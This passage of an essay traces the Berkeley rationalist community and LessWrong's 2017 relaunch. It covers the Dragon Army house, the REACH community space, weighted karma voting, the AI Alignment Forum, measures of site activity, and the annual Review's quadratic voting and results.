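In the LessWrong discussion of the *Retrospective*, one reader doubted that housework has this structure, since someone who cleans a sink leaves it cleaner whatever the others do. A housemate replied with the example of someone who cancels an important engagement to be on time for a house event and then finds others late or absent. The model therefore fits the group activities better than the chores.

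The same housemate thought the house had been 10% to 30% better than if the same people had lived together without a clear structure, but had basically failed at its stated goals. He disagreed with Sabien's belief that more rituals, jargon and hand gestures would have made a great difference. In his view, about three obviously important things and about six of uncertain importance had not happened, so it was impossible to tell from the failure which of them had mattered.

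Another commenter traced the failure to Sabien's lack of power. A drill instructor can easily expel a recruit, but Sabien's housemates had signed leases and paid rent, so they could refuse if he asked them to leave. The housemate agreed that this was roughly right, although he believed everyone would have deferred to Sabien if someone had to go. Sabien's own account supports the commenter. He wrote that not wanting members to feel insecure about their housing had led him to make worse decisions for the project. He recommended giving people somewhere else to go after three or four months.

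This is good evidence for Constantin's view, because Sabien set out to run a demanding house and still found it hard to demand much of people in their own home. But this was only one house, and he blamed much of the result on his own poor preparation. Someone better organised and with fewer duties at CFAR might have done more with the same people.

The fears of abuse did not come true. A critic who visited decided the house was not dangerous after meeting residents who could stand up to a strong personality. Sabien overstated the case when he wrote that his harshest opponents had simply been wrong. As another sceptic pointed out, one house without a disaster rules out the claim that disaster was nearly certain, but it is little evidence against the weaker claim that such houses are riskier than ordinary ones.

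### A place to meet

For some years, rationalists in Berkeley used CFAR's office as an informal community centre. The office stopped filling that role as CFAR narrowed its work, and rents were too high for most households to keep a spare room for gatherings. Sarah Spikes opened the Berkeley REACH as a replacement and paid for the first months herself.

Her project led to an argument about who should pay for community life. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a funder of community-building, turned it down, apparently because it expected too little impact. In *Humans need places* (2018), Hoffman argued that this showed a fault in how effective altruists gave money. He wrote that if funders want to know in advance what good a project will do, people trying something new must either promise results they cannot foresee or stick to a bad plan to keep their word, and that work whose benefits are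 hard to count gets no money. He added that anyone who had paid to recruit people into the community had a duty to pay a corresponding share towards looking after them.

A critic in the comments replied that the Centre had funded other projects with uncertain results, and might have thought this one was poor value. The critic argued that the Bay Area already had many rationalist houses, parties and conferences, so a new community space would do more good in a city without them. The critic also guessed that the Centre had refused because REACH was mainly for rationalists. Spikes corrected this, saying she had planned it entirely for effective altruists and opened it to rationalists only after the Centre said no, because the two groups overlapped and both could help to pay.

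The critic was right that a funder can refuse a request and still see the value of friendship and mutual support. Houses and parties are a poor substitute for a public room, however, because newcomers usually need an invitation. Rationalists and effective altruists in Seattle had found a cheaper arrangement, a group house where people who lived elsewhere paid to keep several rooms open to the community.

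Spikes asked for monthly donations through the crowdfunding site Patreon. Her minimum target would cover only the space, and Hoffman wanted donors to pay her for her time as well. On 23 April 2018 Mowshowitz thanked her for doing something badly needed and lamented that the appeal was not even half funded. A later commenter reported that Hoffman had since changed his mind and withdrawn his support.

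Not everyone thought a room would be enough. Under *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission*, a LessWrong post about the two purposes Constantin had wanted to separate, one commenter had mostly given up on Berkeley as a village and thought it had attracted people who were bad at village life. If so, moving the ambitious projects elsewhere would not by itself have produced the caring community Constantin hoped for.

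### Whether conversation replaced writing

Gathering in one city could have weakened LessWrong by letting its writers discuss ideas in person instead of posting them. One commenter under Vaniver's 2015 essay reported having a list of half-formed ideas for posts but sometimes going weeks meeting only people who were at least loosely rationalists. The commenter found it easier to raise an idea at a party, or when housemates came downstairs, than to write an essay and wait for people to argue about whether it belonged on the site.

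People who live together can test ideas over dinner and may improve them faster, but nobody else can use an idea that is discussed only at home. A critic who lived elsewhere complained that rationalists had written more about whether electrons suffer than about daily life in Berkeley, so people deciding whether to move there had little information.

But the commenter under Vaniver's essay also blamed the site, and wanted a place for short, casual posts. In the discussion of Dragon Army, someone with two unwritten posts gave reasons other than having company nearby: high standards, worry about what others would think and a lack of time. Living near other rationalists did not replace writing for several of the people most involved in Berkeley. Constantin and Sabien, among others, wrote a great deal in public, and Salamon had argued for a shared forum while helping to run CFAR.

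The local groups also depended on the forum. In early 2018, while users were deciding whether the new LessWrong should replace the old one, an organiser of the San Francisco meetup wrote that the site was still its main source of newcomers. Another organiser said many people came because they had seen a meetup listed beside something they were reading. Neither gave numbers, and the San Francisco meetup was separate from Berkeley's. But organisers can see who attends and ask how they heard about the meetup, and these two were worried enough to want the listings working before the old site closed.

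What newcomers had read shaped what they hoped to find. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk, 2025) attributes the cults partly to the way the community presented itself. Brennan finds an implicit promise in the Sequences that readers who learn to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping humanity's future. Several people Brennan interviewed thought this was raw material for a cult, although Yudkowsky had shown little interest in leading one and had kept his distance from community-building since the first rationalist group house. Reading alone cannot explain why cults formed, since most respondents to the 2016 survey had never been to a meetup. But someone who moved to Berkeley believing that promise would have had more reason than most to trust anyone who offered to fulfil it.

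## What the new LessWrong changed and what followed

Oliver Habryka had been building the new site for about four months when it opened to everyone on 20 September 2017. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Vaniver (2017) gave Habryka most of the credit and admitted that he himself had lacked some of the skills the job needed and had never quite had the time. Ben Pace ran the project with Habryka, and Vaniver supported them part-time from MIRI. Raymond Arnold did part-time web development, Eric Rogstad helped with the architecture, and Harmanas Chopra helped build the voting system and interview users.

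The team had $90,000, made up of an $80,000 grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Rogstad. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), the team's plan for its closed beta, the old site ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from about 2008, and almost every developer who tried to work on it gave up. The team wrote new code instead of repairing the old code.

### How the design addressed the old problems

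Habryka thought the community could not build on its best ideas of the past five years because nobody knew what they were. People had discussed them on Facebook and forgotten them a week later. He compared this to doing physics with no journals and only one textbook, about ten years old. So he put a library on the front page with the Sequences, a selection of Alexander's essays, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction. Users could also arrange posts into their own sequences, and the team would feature the best ones.

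The library partly provided the shared reading that Salamon had asked for, but it could not ensure that people read it or that writers answered objections. One reader wanted the site to attract psychologists, security officials and biologists, but thought the Harry Potter references would put them off, and asked whether the team had interviewed anyone outside the community. Habryka replied that online communities more often fail by being boring than by being weird.

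To reduce noise, Habryka planned for each new post to appear first on its author's own page, like a personal blog. Moderators and users with enough karma could then promote it to the front page, which ranked posts by votes and age.

Moderators got tools to cancel a user's votes, see who had voted for a post and check which IP address an account came from. The old site lacked these tools when one man was using fake accounts against people he disliked. The team also planned to let a large group of trusted users, the "Sunshine Regiment", pause heated discussions.

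*Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* described two features for writers who valued their independence. Trusted authors would moderate the comments under their own posts, as Yudkowsky did on Facebook, and the site could automatically copy posts from a writer's blog. This was a compromise between a single forum and the diaspora. Alexander could keep Slate Star Codex and still have his essays discussed on LessWrong, although his blog's readers would continue to discuss them on the blog.

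### How much a vote counted

On the new site, votes from users with more karma counted for more, but a vote's weight grew much more slowly than the voter's karma. The weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so a user with 25 karma (5²) had a vote worth 2, while a user with 125 times as much karma, 3,125 (5⁵), had a vote worth 5.

A commenter on the beta plan objected that karma rewards the quantity of writing more than its quality. The logarithmic scale for voting weight limited this effect, since someone who wrote five times as much at the same standard gained only one extra point of weight. The scale was less help against multiple accounts run by one person. Three accounts with 25 karma each could outvote one with 3,125 by 6 to 5, so the site still needed moderators to catch fake accounts.

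Until June 2018, every vote counted at the voter's full strength. The team then introduced separate weak and strong votes so that people with a lot of karma could choose when to use their extra weight. Weighted votes make karma a poor measure of whether the site recovered, because the same amount of approval produced more points than before. Habryka said the rise in karma on the team's own charts was mostly inflation.

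### The vote to replace the old site

In March 2018 the team asked users who had at least 1,000 karma in September 2017 whether to move the new site to lesswrong.com. Of the 376 people eligible, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to archive LessWrong. Turnout was 31%, with 87% of voters in favour, and the move began on 22 March.

The vote did not include an option to keep the old site running. Trike Apps was struggling to keep the old code secure and no longer wanted to maintain it, so if voters had rejected the migration, lesswrong.com would probably have become a static archive. One voter chose migration because archiving would have stopped authors from editing their old posts. Another was disappointed by the new site but voted for it because the conversation was already there. A third, who wanted the team to fix the comment box before migrating, chose neither option. The result shows that most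 voters preferred the new site to closure, but not that they preferred it to the old site.

The comment box drew some of the angriest complaints. It was supposed to turn typed symbols into formatting as people wrote, but it broke links that contained underscores. Other users found the pages slow or hard to use on a phone, and one with an old browser could not log in at all. Meetup organisers wanted the return of the listings that used to appear beside each post. Arnold was reluctant to bring them back because he wanted readers to focus on one thing on each page.

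Some of the critics moved to GreaterWrong, which shows the same posts and comments on simpler pages. A user called clone of saturn wrote its server code, and Said Achmiz designed its interface. They could do this because Habryka's team had let outside programs read from and write to the site's database. Even a harsh critic of the new design praised that decision. But GreaterWrong had only about a thirtieth of the main site's traffic, so most readers used the new design.

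### The AI Alignment Forum

In 2018 the team used the same software to launch the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Habryka (2024) writes in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that newcomers in 2017 could hardly learn the subject from public writing. People learned most of it in conversations with a few researchers, mainly at MIRI or around Paul Christiano, who had his own research programme. Habryka estimates that learning enough to contribute would have taken more than 200 hours of reading in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020.

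These are his own estimates, and he published them while asking for donations. But he also quotes researchers who describe particular effects. Evan Hubinger said that Alex Zhu's 2018 guide to Christiano's programme was the first thing that made him feel he understood all of it, and a major reason he later came to work on it. Yudkowsky answered Zhu's guide in public. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

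Zhu's guide could also have appeared on a blog, so it is weaker evidence that the forum mattered than Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano had a blog about alignment but published that essay, one of his most influential, only on the forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him feel better about posting dialogues that had previously been private or on Arbital.

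Discussion on the new forum did not return to its old volume. In November 2018 a commenter on Said Achmiz's *History of LessWrong* (2018), a set of activity charts, found it strange that alignment posts got so few comments. Decision theory posts had once drawn many more, although far fewer people were presumably working on that subject.

### Whether activity recovered

*The Decline of Discussion* (2014) found that the number of posts on LessWrong had been falling since 2011. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka puts activity in 2016 at about a quarter of its peak, but he dates the peak to 2015, several years after posts began to fall.

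Ruben Bloom's *Data analysis of LW* (2019) contains the most careful comparison of the old and new sites. Bloom, who worked for the new site, counted how many different people took part in each kind of activity in a month.

| Monthly users | Level by May 2019, compared with the old site |
|---|---|
| Posting | About 75% of earlier levels |
| Commenting | Far below earlier levels |
| Voting | Recovered, with more new voters each month than the old site ever had |
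| Viewing while logged in | Recovered, with more new viewers each month than the old site ever had |

The figures for viewers are rough. The site logged everyone out in March 2018, and people who kept reading without logging back in were no longer counted. Some older users had also opened new accounts, which made them look like newcomers. Neither problem is likely to explain the gap between posting and commenting.

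Posts had become longer, with a median of about 1,000 words against 500 on the old site. Bloom suspected that people had moved their casual conversation from LessWrong to Facebook and other social media. When Habryka published his plan, one commenter had warned that it did nothing to bring back insightful, slightly lazy people who argued for fun. Consistent with that warning, the number of people who commented at least four times a week had fallen, as had their share of all commenters. After seeing Said's charts, another user wondered why the relaunch had changed so little, and Habryka agreed that its effect on the number of comments was fairly small. This measure mattered most to Salamon, who wanted people to answer each other's arguments as well as read them.

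Bloom also found that few newcomers stayed. About 30% came back in the month after signing up, the same as on the old site, but only about 5% were still returning after three months, compared with 20% on the old site. Bloom had little confidence in these numbers. New arrivals were roughly replacing the people who left, so most measures had hardly grown since the launch. When a commenter argued that a site of real value should grow without trying, Bloom agreed and inferred that LessWrong was not yet giving its users much value.

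In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere concluded that the community had recovered, based on the number of new users with at least 500 or 1,000 karma. He pointed out that this measure was unfair to recent users, who had had less time to collect karma. Weighted votes bias it the other way, because they made 500 karma easier to reach than on the old site.

Sempere also tried to estimate the value of the writing. Readers cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020. He counted every hundred votes as two weeks of a researcher's work, which came to about 17 years of research from a site with a staff of six. The two-week figure is a guess, and he wondered how many of the posts would have been written even without LessWrong. MIRI's employees had written about a quarter of the most popular posts, and MIRI would have employed them whether or not the site existed.

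### The first Review

Habryka had wanted good posts to enter a canon, and in November 2019 the team began an annual Review to choose them. It started with posts from 2018, so that people could judge each one after at least a year. An organiser explained that exciting posts earn karma and controversial ones attract comments. Users would compare posts with one another in the Review and consider which had lasted.

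Users spent about two weeks nominating posts, and 75 received the two nominations they needed. People then spent a month reviewing those posts, sometimes their own. The 430 users with at least 1,000 karma could then vote for twelve days, until 19 January 2020.

*Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020) explains how the voting worked. Voters first sorted posts into five groups, from "No" to "Crucial", and the site converted these into numbers that voters could adjust. Each voter had 500 points. The first vote for a post used 1 point, the second used 2 more, the third 3 more, and so on, so *n* votes took *n*(*n* + 1)/2 points. With 10 points, someone could give four votes to one post or one vote each to ten posts. Votes against a post used the same number of points.

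This system, a form of quadratic voting, lets people show how strongly they feel about a post by casting several votes on it, but each extra vote uses more points than the last. One voter used 465 points to cast 30 votes against the essay *Realism about rationality*, leaving 35 points for the other 74 posts. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019) proposed the method to reward writers for good ideas and to let everyone know which ideas the community valued.

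Only 59 people voted, 14% of those eligible, while 39 users wrote 120 reviews. The top five posts were:

| Post | Author | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agents* | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | 209 |
| *The Rocket Alignment Problem* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 183 |
| *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 133 |
| *Arguments about fast takeoff* | Paul Christiano | 98 |
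| *The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge* | Ben Pace | 95 |

Of the 75 posts, 20 (27%) were about AI, including three of the top four. AI posts ranked this high in large part because of users of the AI Alignment Forum. They gave *Embedded Agents* 101 of its 209 points, though it would still have come first without them. Without their points, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, which discusses how suddenly AI might become very powerful, would have fallen from 98 points to 38 and out of the top ten.

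The lower rankings are much less reliable. A typical post had votes from only 17 people, and two or three of them could move it ten places. For the first half of the voting, the site also showed everyone the posts in the same order, which gave those at the top of the page 15% to 30% more voters. One post finished with a score of −142, which a commenter attributed to its author rather than its contents. Scores had a correlation of only about 0.36 with the posts' original karma, so the Review did more than reproduce the karma ranking, although with so few voters some of the difference must be chance.

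### Which writers came back

The Review also gives some evidence on whether LessWrong could recover without Yudkowsky and Alexander. They each wrote two of the sixteen posts in its top fifteen, which included a tie for fifteenth place. Other people, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Valentine Smith, wrote the remaining twelve. That counts against Alexander's view that nobody else could hold the site together, although good essays by many authors could still lack the unity he admired in Yudkowsky's.

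Yudkowsky was still important to the relaunch. The team asked him to publish his book *Inadequate Equilibria* on the site to draw readers, and it began appearing there on 28 October 2017, less than six weeks after the open beta started. Activity began to rise at about that time, so Bloom's figures don't show how much of the increase came from the book and how much from the new software. *The Rocket Alignment Problem* was published in 2018, but Yudkowsky had written it earlier for Arbital.

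Habryka had named six writers as able to cover Yudkowsky's subjects. Only one of them, Alexander, reached the top fifteen, and he was still writing mainly for Slate Star Codex. Bloom found that many of the old site's most important contributors still visited but posted and commented far less than before.

### The site and the Review since then

For each year from 2018 to 2020, the team turned the best posts into a printed book. LessWrong's table of the Reviews lists no book for 2021.

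The Review has grown. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026) reports that 94 people wrote reviews and 363 voted, about six times as many voters as in the first Review, although only 135 cast six or more votes. Users had nominated 671 of the year's 4,826 posts, and 196 reached the final vote. In the first Review every eligible voter had the same 500 points, but the site now multiplies each person's votes by a strength based on their karma.

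Habryka reported in 2024 that activity was four to five times its 2017 level on almost every measure, and about twice the old site's peak. Most of that growth must have come after Bloom's analysis, which found hardly any. Many of the measures peaked in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and Yudkowsky's public warnings about AI brought people to the site. The relaunch did not cause that interest, but if the site had become an archive instead, those visitors would have had no one to talk to there.

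In 2025 the site had 4.2 million visitors, almost twice as many as the year before. It still depends on donations. At the end of that year Habryka was trying to raise $3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that now runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone needed about $2 million to keep going through 2026, and he expected to close it if he raised less than $1.4 million.
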